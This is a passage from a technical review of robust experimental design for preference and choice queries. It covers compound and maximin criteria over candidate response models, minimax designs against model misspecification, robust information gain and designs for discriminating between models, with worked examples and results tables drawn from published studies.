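A system that already ranks queries by Fisher information under one model can rank them for several candidate models by computing this sum. The computation grows in proportion to the number of models. If the models include different interactions, x has different entries under each model.

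Exchange algorithms only accept improvements, so they can get stuck at a design that no single change improves, even when a much better one exists. Simulated annealing avoids some of these traps by sometimes accepting a worse design. Mao and Kessels (2026), in *Simulated Annealing for Model-Robust Partial Profile Choice Designs in Healthcare Preference Studies*, accept a worse design with probability

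exp((new score − old score) / T)

where the "temperature" T falls during the search, so that large steps backwards become rare. If the search accepts nothing for 1,000 steps, the temperature returns to its starting value. Mao and Kessels compared this method with an older two-stage coordinate-exchange algorithm in 144 simulated settings, giving both the same running time. The older algorithm's designs were less efficient in every setting, with an average of 92.6% of the efficiency of the annealed ones and a low of 83%. A poor search can therefore waste as many queries as a moderately wrong model.

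The searches are feasible on ordinary computers. In 2006, Woods and colleagues needed two and a half minutes on a desktop to find a design with 16 runs for three models, and seven minutes to find one with 16 distinct runs for nine models.

An alternative is to find the best proportions first, then round them to whole numbers of queries. Woods and Lewis did this for a logistic model with four variables and five equally weighted parameter vectors. The best design used 16 different points, whereas a model with five parameters needs at least five. One point received only 0.3% of the runs, which would round to zero in any experiment of ordinary size. The rounded design still scored close to the maximum possible for its number of runs, while a standard factorial design did poorly.

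### Choosing the list and the model weights

Woods and Lewis interpret the model weights as the designer's prior beliefs about which model is true, while van Cranenburgh and Collins interpret them as the probabilities that the analyst will fit each model once the data are in. The two can differ. Under the second interpretation, a team that will fit the plain logistic model whatever the data show should put all its weight on that model, which would defeat the purpose of protecting against other ways of answering.

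Most published designs use equal weights. Van Cranenburgh, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2024), in *On the impact of decision rule assumptions in experimental designs*, surveyed Germans about coastal protection and gave utility and regret a half each in two of their four experiments because they didn't expect either to dominate. (They also found no evidence that designs optimised for utility make people choose by utility.)

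Unequal weights can greatly reduce the number of extra queries needed when the favoured model is true. In the four-model example, suppose the designer gives 70% to the model with a feature weight of 1 and no lapses, and 10% to each of the others. The best single feature difference, x, rises from 1.4 under equal weights to about 1.8. If the favoured model is true, the design then needs 11 extra queries per hundred instead of 41. But if the feature weight is 2 and people lapse, it needs about 260 queries to match 100 from the best design for that model, compared with 133 at x = 1.4. A designer who can't accept that can use a worst-case criterion, which maximizes the lowest efficiency directly.

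The effect of equal weights also depends on how the designer divides up the possibilities. If the list contains the logistic, probit and regret models, utility maximisation gets two-thirds of the weight, even though the logistic and probit curves are nearly the same. The designer can avoid counting near-duplicates twice by dividing the weight among families of models first, and then among the members of each family.

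The same issue arises when a few parameter vectors represent a whole range. In their crystallography example, Woods and colleagues compared three sets of vectors: the midpoint alone, the midpoint plus eight corners of the region, and nine vectors spread evenly through it. In the region with the largest coefficients, where the factorial design had a median efficiency of 0.07, the evenly spread set gave a median of 0.41, the midpoint alone 0.35, and the midpoint plus corners 0.32. Adding the corners also gave worse results than the midpoint alone in the other two regions. The best designs for extreme parameter values poorly represent the best designs for values in between, so adding extreme cases to a single central guess can make the result worse.

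Designing for a weighted average protects against little beyond the candidate models it includes. Walker, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *D-efficient or deficient?*, found that the robustness of designs averaged over parameter values depends on how wide a spread the designer assumed, and that random designs remained robust over a wider range. An adaptive system can also start with rough model weights and revise them as people answer.

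### Evidence on interactions

Woods and colleagues tested the compound criterion on their two-variable experiment with an uncertain response curve and a possible interaction. The resulting compromise design had efficiencies of 0.77, 0.80, 0.64 and 0.86 under the four models. At worst, it needed 56% more runs than the best design for the true model, whereas designs made for a single model had needed up to nine times as many or could not estimate the true model at all.

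That test used a single set of parameter values. They also drew 10,000 sets for a logistic model with or without an interaction, and found a new compromise design for each set. The median efficiency was 0.84–0.89 without the interaction and 0.92–0.96 with it. The lowest efficiencies in the samples were between 0.34 and 0.50.

A wrong guess about the parameters can cancel the benefit of a compromise design. For an experiment on packing peeled potatoes, Woods and colleagues built such a design for three models of increasing size. Its efficiencies were 0.82, 0.72 and 0.81, compared with 0.60, 0.34 and 0.56 for the standard design that the food company had used. When they kept the compromise design fixed and drew other plausible parameter values, it was still clearly more efficient than the standard design under the two smaller models, but the two were about equal under the largest.

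*Model-Robust Design of Conjoint Choice Experiments* (Yu, Goos and Vandebroek, 2008) introduced a criterion for choice experiments that sums the log-determinant per parameter for two models, one with interactions and one without. This is the compound criterion for two equally weighted models. Mao and Kessels extend it to healthcare surveys whose questions are easier to answer because some attributes are the same for both options.

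Their main simulation has 24 questions, each with two options described by six attributes. In each question, one attribute is constant, meaning it is the same in both options. The model without interactions has nine parameters, and the larger model adds three for interactions between the first attribute and two others. Keeping the first attribute constant helps to estimate these interactions. For example, if both options are preventive treatments, the answer shows how much another attribute matters for prevention, and a similar question about two cures shows whether it matters equally for cures. The design for the larger model keeps the first attribute constant in 15 of the 24 questions. The compromise design also keeps it constant more often than the design for the smaller model does.

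Mao and Kessels compared the designs under ten assumptions about the true interactions. The table gives each design's efficiency relative to a design optimised for the interactions assumed in that case.

| True interactions | Design without interactions | Design with interactions | Compromise design |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Both, size 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Both, size 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
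| Average over all ten cases | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

If there are no interactions, the compromise design needs about two extra queries per hundred. If both interactions are present at the larger size, it needs six or seven extra, while the design that ignored them needs 35 extra.

Oddly, the compromise beats the design with interactions even when both interactions are present. This is probably because the design with interactions allowed for much larger ones than the simulation contained. Its prior for them had a standard deviation of 1, while their true sizes were between 0.1 and 0.3. The compromise gave half its weight to a model where the interactions are exactly zero, which was closer to the truth in every case. Larger interactions would probably shrink the compromise's lead. All ten true models were also on the list or were special cases of a model on it, so the simulation didn't test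 answers that fit none of the listed models.

Mao and Kessels then redesigned a real survey about which healthcare interventions the public wants to prioritise. The original researchers had planned for 27 parameters, but 21 remained after they dropped the interactions that weren't significant. Relative to a design built for the 21-parameter model, the original design had an efficiency of 0.79 and the compromise design 0.90. To match the precision of the 21-parameter design, the original would need 27 extra respondents per hundred and the compromise 11. In simulated surveys of 300 people, the original design had a mean squared error 46% higher than the design built for the true model, while the compromise design's error was 2% higher.

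Only part of this improvement comes from the compound criterion, because the original design also came from the older two-stage algorithm and used a different prior for the interactions. A fairer comparison is with the design that Mao and Kessels optimised for no interactions using their own algorithm. That design had an efficiency of 0.76.

### Evidence on utility and regret

Van Cranenburgh and Collins measure most directly how much efficiency a design loses by guarding against a different decision rule. For the choice between bus, train and car, they varied the model weight on utility maximisation over seven values from 0 to 1. They ran the search 15 times for each value, for 12 hours each time, producing 105 designs. They averaged each D-error over a prior for the time and cost weights, so the designs also allow for uncertainty about those weights.

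The losses of about 20% and 35% from designing for the wrong rule come from the single-rule designs in this set. (Van Cranenburgh and Collins give the second as 37% because they divide by 0.215, but their own average is 0.218.) Under the two rules, one mixed design had D-errors only 3% and 7% above the lowest of any single-rule design.

The 20% and 35% losses aren't comparable with the small differences of 3% and 7%, though. The losses were calculated from averages over 15 runs of the search. The small differences are between the best mixed design, picked from 45, and the best single-rule designs.

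| D-error | If people maximise utility | If people minimise regret |
|---|---|---|
| Designs for the right rule, average | 0.229 | 0.218 |
| Designs for the wrong rule, average | 0.274 | 0.295 |
| Designs for a single rule, best | 0.222 | 0.203 |
| Selected mixed design | 0.228 | 0.217 |
| Another mixed design, from their worked example | 0.223 | 0.232 |

The selected mixed design does no worse than the average design for the right rule. The other mixed design, which van Cranenburgh and Collins made earlier with equal weights, is within 1% of the best design under utility but 14% above the best under regret. The average single-rule design is also 3% or 7% worse than the best one, so luck in the search evidently matters about as much as the loss from mixing. The figures fit a loss from mixing of anywhere from nothing to about 14%. Even 14% is below the average losses of 20% and 35% from guessing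 the wrong rule.

These percentages equal the percentage of extra queries needed only if the D-error includes the exponent 1/k. The formula that van Cranenburgh and Collins print has no exponent. With the five parameters in this example, a 20% difference in the raw determinant would correspond to only 4% more queries, and a 35% difference to 6%.

Their other results show that the software does use the exponent. For a smaller design with three parameters, they list the minimum number of respondents needed for each estimate to be statistically significant. These numbers imply variances of about 0.020, 0.85 and 0.76, whose product is 0.013. The determinant of a covariance matrix cannot exceed the product of its variances, but the D-error they report for this design is 0.043, so it can't be the raw determinant. With an exponent of one-third, a D-error of 0.043 corresponds to a determinant of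 about 0.00008, which is well within the limit. A 20% higher D-error therefore does mean 20% more respondents for the same precision.

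## Designing for the worst case

A design with a good average efficiency can still be poor under the one model that turns out to be true. A maximin design protects against this by making the lowest efficiency on the list as high as possible. It maximises

minₛ effₛ(ξ)

where effₛ(ξ) is the D-efficiency of design ξ under model s. Model weights play no part, so the designer only decides which models are plausible enough to list. As with the ordinary average of efficiencies, the software first has to search for the best design under each model.

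Minimising the largest D-error would avoid those searches, but the result depends only on the model that is hardest to estimate. In the four-model example, this is always the model with a weight of 2 and lapses, so the chosen query is the best one for that model, x = 0.98. That query has an efficiency of 0.43 if the weight is 1 and nobody lapses.

### The four-model example

Only two of the four models determine the maximin solution. Efficiency rises with x up to 2.4 in the model with a weight of 1 and no lapses, but falls once x passes 0.98 in the model with a weight of 2 and lapses. The two curves cross at x = 1.43, where both models have an efficiency of about 0.725 and the other two have efficiencies of 0.86 and 0.95. At this x, the designer needs at most 138 queries to match 100 of the best ones, whichever of the four models is true. Mixing different values of x does not lower that maximum.

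The best average design was at x = 1.38, with a worst case of 144 queries, so the two criteria nearly agree. They agree because the list of models is balanced. Large feature differences work best under one extreme model and small ones under the other, and any design near the crossing does well under the two in between. The maximin design is a compromise design with unusual model weights: 63% on the model with weight 1 and no lapses, and 37% on the one with weight 2 and lapses.

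The two criteria lead to different designs when most of the listed models are similar. Suppose a designer lists ten models without lapses. Nine have a weight of 1 and nearly identical response curves, and the tenth has a weight of 4. The table shows how many queries each design needs to match 100 of the best queries for the true model.

| Design | Queries at x = 2.3 | Queries at x = 0.7 | Needed if the weight is 1 | Needed if the weight is 4 |
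|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average, equal model weights | 89% | 11% | 110 | about 780 |
| Maximin | 42% | 58% | 177 | 177 |

Adding or removing near-duplicates changes the first row but not the second. Averaged over the ten models, though, both designs need 177 queries, and a design with 71% of its queries at x = 2.3 would need only about 150. The maximin designer accepts a higher average in exchange for a guaranteed limit.

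Both designs use two values of x because no single query suits weights as far apart as 1 and 4. The best single value, x = 1.1, has an efficiency of 0.52 under either weight, compared with 0.56 for the maximin mixture. Wider uncertainty generally calls for a larger number of distinct queries. *Robustness of Design* (Wiens, 2015) cites King and Wong's worst-case designs for a two-parameter logistic model, which need up to nine design points when the parameter ranges are wide.

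### Guarding against interactions

The maximin criterion is well suited to interactions between attributes, which are common and hard to predict. In Mao and Kessels' example, people can't judge how bad a migraine is from its severity without also knowing how long it lasts. *Maximin Model Robust Discrete Choice Experiments* (Errore, Nachtsheim and Li, 2013) constructs choice designs that maximise the lowest efficiency over three kinds of model: those with only main effects, those that add interactions between pairs of attributes, and full second-order models.

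Designing for the largest model alone would make all three estimable, but it would waste queries if the interactions were absent. In the cases tabulated earlier from Mao and Kessels's simulations, the compromise design had the highest minimum efficiency of the three designs, so a designer choosing by worst case would also have picked it.

A list of every possible set of interactions quickly becomes too long. Six attributes have 15 pairs, which make 32,768 possible sets. *Model-robust two-level designs using coordinate exchange algorithms and a maximin criterion* deals with experiments in which an unknown subset of the interactions is active. Earlier researchers had looked for the designs that could estimate the most models, and had broken ties by average D-efficiency.

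### A straight line fitted to a curve

A list protects against the models on it. Box and Draper took a step towards dropping the list in 1959, by asking how to design an experiment when the analyst will fit a simple model that is probably wrong. Wiens works through their simplest case. The analyst fits a straight line to measurements taken at values of x between −1 and 1, but the true average response also contains a term cx². The measurement noise has standard deviation σ, and m is the average of x² over the n design points. For a symmetric design, the squared prediction error, added up over the whole range, is

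(2σ²/n) · (1 + 1/(3m)) + 2c² · [(m − 1/3)² + 4/45]

The first term is variance, and the second is squared bias. The 4/45 comes from the part of the curve that no straight line can fit.

Variance is smallest at m = 1, with half the measurements at each end of the range. Bias is smallest at m = 1/3, the value for evenly spread points. Moving from the ends to the even spread raises the variance by half, from 2.67σ²/n to 4σ²/n, but cuts the squared bias to a sixth, from 1.07c² to 0.18c². The even spread has the lower total error once c² exceeds 1.5σ²/n. With 100 measurements, the threshold for c is 0.12σ, a bend that would be hard to see in a plot of the data. With 10,000 measurements, it is 0.012σ.

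Box and Draper concluded that when variance and bias both matter, the best design is close to the one that ignores variance. The formula gives a similar result, because if the two terms contribute equally at the optimum, the best m is 0.39, much nearer to 1/3 than to 1.

### Departures of any shape

Box and Draper had to specify what kind of curve the true response might be. Huber removed that requirement in 1975. He modeled the true average response as a line plus an unknown function ψ(x), which could have any shape as long as its size stayed within a limit. Wiens later extended the approach to many other models.

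The construction starts by pinning down which line the analyst is trying to estimate, because anyone could move part of ψ into the line. The target is the line closest to the true response, in squared distance over the whole range, so ψ is whatever remains. The designer then limits the total of ψ² over the range to τ²/n. Dividing by n keeps bias and standard error in proportion as the experiment grows. For each design, the largest squared prediction error that any permitted ψ can cause is proportional to

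(1 − ν) · variance + ν · bias, with ν = τ²/(σ² + τ²)

and the minimax design makes this as small as possible. At ν = 0 the designer trusts the line completely, and at ν = 1 only bias counts.

*Optimal Robust Bounded Bias and Bounded Variance Designs* (Wiens, 2025) calculates the trade-off for a straight line with 40 equally spaced values of x to choose from.

| Design | Variance | Worst-case squared bias | Extra measurements if the line is right |
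|---|---|---|---|
| Half at each end | 54.0 | 20 | none |
| Minimax, ν = 0.2 | 55.1 | 7.4 | 2% |
| Evenly spread | 80 | 1 | 48% |

Accepting 2% more variance removes almost two-thirds of the worst-case squared bias, whereas removing nearly all of it requires accepting 48% more. The design with 2% more variance still puts its measurements near the ends, but spreads them over several neighbouring values. In the handbook chapter, Wiens turns this into a rule of thumb, which is to spread the repeated points of the ordinary optimal design into nearby clusters.

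On a continuous range, Huber's set of departures allows ψ to have a tall, narrow spike exactly where the design takes its measurements, because the spike adds almost nothing to the total of ψ². Every design with finitely many points therefore has an unlimited worst case. Wiens answers that it is better to approximate a design for a rich set of departures than to use an exact design for an unrealistically small set. Other statisticians limited the height of ψ instead, but their designs often put all the measurements at a few extreme points, where they can't reveal a curve in the middle. Restricting x to a finite grid, as in the table, also keeps the worst case finite.

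### Departures from the logistic model

For preference queries, the unknown function goes inside the response curve:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x − f(x)))

Swapping the two options has to swap the answer probabilities, so f(−x) = −f(x). This rules out Box and Draper's symmetric curve but allows lapses and some other departures. Lapses are a small departure when the comparison is close and a large one when it is obvious. With a weight of 1 and a lapse rate of 0.1, f is −0.11 at x = 1, −0.45 at x = 2.4 and −3.1 at x = 6.

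Adewale and Wiens (2009), in *Robust designs for misspecified logistic models*, developed criteria for this setting, and Adewale and Xu extended them a year later to a wrong response curve. Mukhopadhyay and Das (2020), in *Selection of Designs for Model Misspecification in Generalized Linear Models*, give the approximate bias that a departure causes in the fitted weights:

bias ≈ H⁻¹ Σᵢ ξᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) xᵢ

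Here H is the Fisher information per query under the assumed model, ξᵢ is the share of queries at xᵢ, pᵢ is the true answer probability, and qᵢ is the probability that the assumed model gives at the target weights. For the lapse example with every query at x = 2.4, the formula gives a bias of −0.23, while the exact bias is −0.19. A designer can use the formula to estimate the bias from a suspected departure from the assumed model without fitting anything.

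Mukhopadhyay and Das also compare designs using real yes-or-no data, which record whether grain beetles died when exposed to ten concentrations of ethylene oxide. A logistic model linear in concentration fitted badly, with a deviance of 36.2 on 8 degrees of freedom. Adding a flexible f reduced the deviance to 5.0. They then compared the prediction errors of three designs over many plausible parameter values. In the upper half of the error distribution, the standard optimal design had larger worst-case errors than either the original ten-concentration design or a simple alternative.

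Wiens and Li, in *A robust treatment of a dose–response study*, redesigned a published experiment to work for a range of response curves, including the logistic curve the original experimenters assumed. Wiens (2010), in *Robustness of design for the testing of lack of fit*, constructed designs for yes-or-no data that can be used both for estimation and for testing whether the assumed model fits.

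### Worst-case information gain

Expected information gain, the usual score for queries in robotics, depends on the prior as well as the response model. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (Go and Isaac, 2022) illustrates this with a doctor who chooses between two blood tests. Test A almost never misses the disease but gives a false alarm in half of healthy patients. Test B errs about 18% of the time in both directions. If half of patients have the disease, each test gains about 0.31 bits. If only 30% have it, test A gains 0.23 bits and test B gains 0.26. A cautious doctor who isn't sure that half of patients have the disease would choose test B.

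Go and Isaac generalise this with an ambiguity set, which contains every prior whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from the stated prior is at most ε. They score a query by its lowest expected gain over the set. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they hold the overall answer probabilities fixed, which changes the result by at most ε. The score then requires a search over a single number λ:

robust gain = −min over λ of [λε + λ log E exp(−D(w)/λ)]

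D(w) measures how much the answer probabilities under weights w differ from the overall probabilities, and E averages over the prior. The formula gives extra influence to the weights under which the query is least informative. A system that already estimates information gain from sampled weight vectors can reuse those samples to compute the robust score. In a test on preference questions with ε = 0.2, using the robust score lowered some queries' scores much more than others and changed which query ranked best.

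Go and Isaac treat the response model as certain. They write down a version that also varies the response model, but don't test it. In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) allow both the prior and the response model to be wrong, and derive the score from a game.

The first player, the experimenter, chooses a design or a probability distribution over designs. The second player, called nature, sees that distribution and chooses q, the true joint probabilities of weights and answers. The experimenter's payoff is how much the answers improve a forecast of the weights over the prior when q generates the data. Without limits, nature would make the answers unrelated to the weights and the payoff would be zero. The divergence of q from the experimenter's model p, averaged over the designs, therefore can't exceed a budget ρ.

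Abdulsamad and colleagues solve nature's problem with a Lagrange multiplier β, which sets a price on divergence. Nature minimises

payoff + β · KL(q ‖ p)

The solution is a geometric mixture of the experimenter's model, with exponent α = β/(1 + β), and a model in which answers carry no information, with exponent 1 − α. Substituting it back gives the robust expected information gain, a quantity known in information theory as Sibson's α-mutual information:

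robust gain = α/(α − 1) · log Σ_y [Σ_w p(w) p(y|w)^α]^(1/α)

where y runs over the possible answers. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes ordinary expected information gain. As α approaches 0, the gain vanishes for every design. The game also determines how the experimenter should learn from an answer, by raising its probability to the power α before applying Bayes' rule, so that each answer counts for less than a full one.

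In the example where the weight is either +1 or −1, using the robust gain with α = 0.5 lowers the score from 0.59 to 0.37 bits at x = 2.4 and from 0.94 to 0.78 bits at x = 5. The comparison at x = 2.4 loses a larger share of its gain because one answer in twelve points to the wrong sign. For α near 1, the robust gain is roughly the ordinary gain minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the information an answer provides.

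Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the method on two problems with deliberately wrong models, simulating 10,000 experiments for each. In linear regression, the true noise had heavier tails than the assumed normal distribution. In an A/B test, which compares the success rates of two versions of something, the counts varied more than the assumed binomial model allows. Ordinary Bayesian updating gave badly overconfident results in both, and lower values of α reduced the overconfidence. The table gives the typical error of the estimates.

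| α | A/B test, random design | A/B test, optimised design | Regression, random design | Regression, optimised design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary) | 0.109 | 0.106 | 0.682 | 0.257 |
| 0.115 | 0.090 | 0.071 | 0.478 | 0.250 |
| 0.056 | 0.101 | 0.075 | 0.462 | 0.247 |

With optimised designs, the error fell by a third in the A/B test but by only 4% in regression. Much of the benefit comes from the cautious updating, which also lowered the error with random designs, by 17% in the A/B test and 32% in regression.

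A larger A/B test with 100 subjects shows that maximizing worst-case information gain doesn't necessarily spread the measurements out. The ordinary criterion assigned 41 subjects to the first version. The robust criterion assigned 18 at α = 0.278 and none at 0.147 and below, leaving the estimate for that version equal to the prior. The error still fell, from 0.106 to 0.071 at α = 0.147, but the simulation drew the true success rates from the same prior, so relying on the prior was safe. A preference learner that similarly ignored a feature would do badly if its prior for that feature were wrong.

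The robust gain usually has to be estimated by simulation, and because the estimates are noisy, the design with the highest estimate tends to be one whose gain is overestimated. Abdulsamad and colleagues instead optimise a probability distribution over designs, with a penalty for moving far from an initial distribution. In a regression problem with ten parameters and 256 outer samples, this reduced the average shortfall relative to the best design from 0.28 to 0.02.

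### Are the worst cases plausible?

A method that assumes an opponent may waste queries on events that never happen, because people answering preference queries aren't trying to defeat the design. Abdulsamad and colleagues acknowledge that their designs can be too conservative. The size of the budget also looks arbitrary, since nobody knows in advance how wrong the response model is.

This objection is weak against a maximin design over a list of models, because the worst case is a model the designer chose to include, and anyone who finds it implausible can remove it. In the lopsided example, dropping the model with a weight of 4 would save 77 queries per hundred if the true weight is 1.

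For Huber's departures, Wiens's 2025 paper answers the complaint about the budget well. Wiens proves that every minimax design has the lowest variance among designs with the same or smaller worst-case bias, and that every problem of minimising variance under a limit on bias has a minimax design as its solution. The same holds with variance and bias exchanged. The designer therefore doesn't need to believe in any particular value of ν. A team that can take 2% more measurements can look for the lowest worst-case bias which that increase allows, and the table for the straight line shows the result.

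The divergence budgets are harder to defend. Go and Isaac doubt that a definite value of ε can usually be found in advance, and suggest matching it to the error in the simulated gain. Abdulsamad and colleagues call α a subjective choice, like a prior, and leave open how to adjust it as data arrive. Translating a suspected error into divergence helps somewhat. With a weight of 1, a lapse rate of 0.1 uses 0.014 bits of the budget at x = 2.4 but 0.10 bits, seven times as much, at x = 5, where the logistic model gives the expected answer a probability closer to 1. A budget large enough to cover lapses in close comparisons may therefore be too small to cover them in obvious ones, where they do the most damage.

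### A range of reward gaps

For comparisons, spreading out the design means asking questions with several different reward gaps instead of repeating the best question. The next table shows this for a person with a true weight of 1. The second column assumes the person follows the logistic model. The last two columns assume a lapse rate of 0.1 and a plain logistic fit to unlimited data.

| Feature differences, in equal shares | Queries to match 100 at x = 2.4 | Fitted weight | Largest misfit in the choice shares |
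|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 only | 100 | 0.81 | none |
| 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8 | 103 | 0.81 | 0.9 percentage points |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 129 | 0.81 | 1.6 percentage points |
| 1, 2.4 and 6 | 182 | 0.64 | 5.4 percentage points |

Wiens's rule of thumb, used in the second row, requires only three extra queries per hundred. But it hardly helps against lapses, because the logistic curve can still fit all three choice shares to within a percentage point. In the last row, the misfit is large enough to notice after a few hundred answers: the person picks the better option 71%, 88% and 95% of the time, while the fitted model predicts 65%, 82% and 98%.

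The widest spread also gives the worst estimate of the weight. This is consistent with the theory of Huber and Wiens, which aims for the best approximation over the whole range of x rather than the weight a person would have without lapses. Someone learning a reward function usually wants that weight. Including smaller gaps keeps the plain logistic estimate closer to it, as the fitted weight of 0.90 at x = 0.5 showed. Very large gaps help only if the analyst also fits a lapse rate.

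When the weights are uncertain, varying the feature differences across queries helps more directly, because some queries will have useful reward gaps whatever the weights are. This probably helps explain why Walker and colleagues found that random designs were robust over a wider range of parameter values than optimised ones.

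## Asking questions that tell response models apart

In the four-model example, the best compromise design uses x = 1.38 for every query, and the maximin design uses x = 1.43. Both limit the damage from lapses, but neither can show whether people lapse, because a single repeated query can't distinguish a lapse model from the logistic one. To test the response model, the designer needs a discrimination design, which is meant to show which of several models is right.

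### The misfit left after refitting

Two models can disagree strongly about a question and still agree once someone refits one of them. Atkinson and Fedorov allowed for this in 1975 with a criterion called T-optimality, for measurements with normal noise. The designer assumes that one model is true, with particular parameter values, and finds the parameter values that bring the rival model closest to it. A T-optimal design makes the remaining misfit as large as possible. With η(x) for the true average response, η₂(x, θ) for the rival's prediction and ξᵢ for the share of measurements at xᵢ, it maximises

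min over θ of Σᵢ ξᵢ [η(xᵢ) − η₂(xᵢ, θ)]²

Dette and Titoff (2009), in *Optimal Discrimination Designs*, consider a case where the true model is 1 + x + x³, for x between −1 and 1, and the rival is a straight line. The line with the smallest maximum error leaves a difference of x³ − ¾x, which reaches its largest size, ¼, at x = −1, −½, ½ and 1. Every T-optimal design takes all its measurements at those points, because even the best line is furthest off there.

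Squared differences don't suit yes-or-no answers, so López-Fidalgo, Tommasi and Trandafir replaced them in 2007 with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Aletti, May and Tommasi (2014), in *KL-optimum designs*, study the resulting criterion. For preference queries, a KL-optimal design maximises

min over w of Σᵢ ξᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ(w))

where pᵢ is the true answer probability at query i and qᵢ(w) is the rival's. This is the sum that a maximum-likelihood fit of the wrong model minimises, so a KL-optimal design makes that model's best fit as bad as possible.

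In the formula, the designer has to treat the lapse model as true and the logistic model as the rival, because the logistic model is a lapse model with a lapse rate of zero. If the rival contains the true model as a special case, refitting it removes the whole misfit and every design scores zero.

Aletti and colleagues describe a simple search for the best design. The software refits the rival model to the current design, finds the query where the refitted rival diverges most from the true model, shifts some of the design's weight to that query, and repeats. Dividing the design's average divergence by the largest divergence at any query gives a lower limit on the design's efficiency, so the software can stop when that ratio reaches, say, 0.99.

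### Easy questions reveal lapses

Suppose a person has a reward weight of 1 and lapses on a tenth of the questions, and the rival is a plain logistic model with the same weight. The divergence per query is 0.003 nats at x = 1.43, 0.010 nats at x = 2.4 and 0.071 nats at x = 5 (one bit is 0.69 nats). At x = 5, a logistic responder picks the worse option about once in 150 questions, while the person who lapses picks it about once in 18.

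After n queries, the log of the likelihood ratio between the two models averages n times the divergence. A ratio of 20 to 1 has a logarithm of 3.0, so 42 answers at x = 5 would typically be enough.

That calculation assumes that the designer knows the weight. If the analyst has to estimate it, any design with a single feature difference scores zero, because a refitted logistic weight reproduces the answers exactly. The refitted weight is 0.56 at x = 5 and 0.81 at x = 2.4. A useful design needs at least two feature differences, with moderate ones to estimate the weight and large ones to detect lapses.

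The next table compares several designs when the options can differ by at most 6. The second column is for a lapse rate of 0, and the last two are for a lapse rate of 0.1.

| Feature differences | Queries to match 100 at x = 2.4 | Divergence left after refitting | Queries for a ratio of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 only | 100 | 0 | never reached |
| 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8, equal shares | 103 | 0.0002 | about 16,000 |
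| 1, 2 and 3, equal shares | 129 | 0.0006 | about 5,200 |
| 1, 2.4 and 6, equal shares | 182 | 0.0111 | about 270 |
| KL-optimal: 57% at 2 and 43% at 6 | 159 | 0.0137 | about 220 |

The KL-optimal design does better on both aims than the equal split between 1, 2.4 and 6, because it places no questions at x = 1, where answers contribute little to either aim.

This design is worth using only if the analyst chooses the response model based on the answers. If people lapse and the analyst fits the plain logistic model anyway, the fitted weight is 0.62. Asking every question at x = 2.4 would have given 0.81, which is closer to the true weight of 1.

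The figure of 220 queries also depends on how consistently people answer. For someone with a weight of 0.5, a feature difference of 6 produces a reward gap of only 3, so the question isn't very easy. The same design then needs about 4,400 queries, and even the best design for that weight would need almost as many.

Some differences between models aren't worth detecting. The best design for distinguishing a probit responder from a logistic one gives a divergence of only about 0.0014 per query, so it takes about 2,100 queries to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1. Designing queries for the wrong model reduces efficiency by about 3%.

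The criterion assumes particular parameter values for the true model, so a bad guess can make the design very inefficient. Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2013), in *Robust T-Optimal Discriminating Designs*, show this with two curves that level off as x grows, one of which has an extra constant term. If the designer sets the constant to −0.25 and its true value is −1, the design's efficiency falls below 15% for some values of another parameter. The experimenter would then need more than six times as many measurements to produce the same misfit. They propose either averaging the criterion over a prior or maximising the lowest efficiency over a range of parameter values, as designers do for estimation.

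### Expected information about the model

An adaptive system can choose each query by its expected information gain about which model is right. Cavagnaro, Myung and colleagues, in *Adaptive Design Optimization*, introduced this approach to cognitive science in 2010. With P(m) for the current probability of model m, the gain from a query is

Σₘ P(m) Σ_y P(y|m) log [P(y|m) / P(y)]

where y runs over the possible answers and P(y) is the answer's probability averaged over the models. To get P(y|m), the system averages the answer's probability over the parameter values that are still plausible under model m. This averaging does the job of refitting.

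In the lapse example, suppose both models are equally likely and both have a known weight of 1. A query at x = 2.4 gains 0.003 bits about which model is right, and one at x = 6 gains 0.021 bits. Now suppose the weight was unknown at first and the system has asked a great many questions at x = 2.4. The logistic model now has a weight of 0.81 and the lapse model a weight of 1. Both predict that the person will choose the better option 88% of the time at x = 2.4, so asking there again gains nothing. At x = 6, the logistic model predicts that the person will choose the worse option 0.8% of the time, and the lapse model predicts 5.2%, so a query there gains 0.014 bits. The criterion therefore makes the system switch to a more informative feature difference without the designer having to plan for it.

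### Experiments on gambles, memory and games

Researchers have tried this criterion mostly on theories of how people choose between gambles. In *Online Simulator-Based Experimental Design for Cognitive Model Selection*, Aushev, Clarte and colleagues (2023) simulated 100 people choosing between pairs of gambles. Each person followed one of four theories: expected utility, a weighted version of expected utility, or one of two versions of prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities. The table shows how often the model that ended up most probable was the right one, with adaptive and random questions. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

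| True theory | Adaptive, 20 questions | Random, 20 questions | Adaptive, 100 questions | Random, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 7% | 33% | 11% | 19% |
| Weighted expected utility | 71% | 39% | 86% | 50% |
| Original prospect theory | 52% | 39% | 70% | 57% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 57% | 29% | 81% | 67% |
| Average of the four | 47% | 35% | 62% | 48% |

On average, 20 adaptive questions did about as well as 100 random ones. The results for individual theories are rough because each was tested on only about 25 simulated people. Still, the adaptive method did strikingly badly on expected utility, where it mostly picked the wrong theory, probably because the weighted version can imitate expected utility closely. Adaptive questions also barely improved predictions of new choices. After 100 questions, the prediction error was 0.07 with adaptive questions and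 0.08 with random ones.

In a second task, Aushev and colleagues compared two formulas for how memories fade. Adaptive questions had no clear advantage there, and both methods identified the right formula about 90% of the time after 100 questions.

Adaptive design wasn't always the fastest method to converge either. In a toy problem, the two models were normal distributions with a positive or a negative mean, and the design set how noisy each measurement would be. After one measurement, the adaptive method identified the right model 97% of the time, compared with about 50% for random designs. But it was the slowest of the three optimising methods at estimating the mean. After four measurements, its error was 0.03, while the other two had errors that rounded to zero. Aushev and colleagues blame a coarse search for the best design. Another likely reason is that the criterion only rewards information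 about which model is right. Once the sign of the mean is certain, every measurement scores zero, however noisy it is, so the criterion doesn't favour precise ones.
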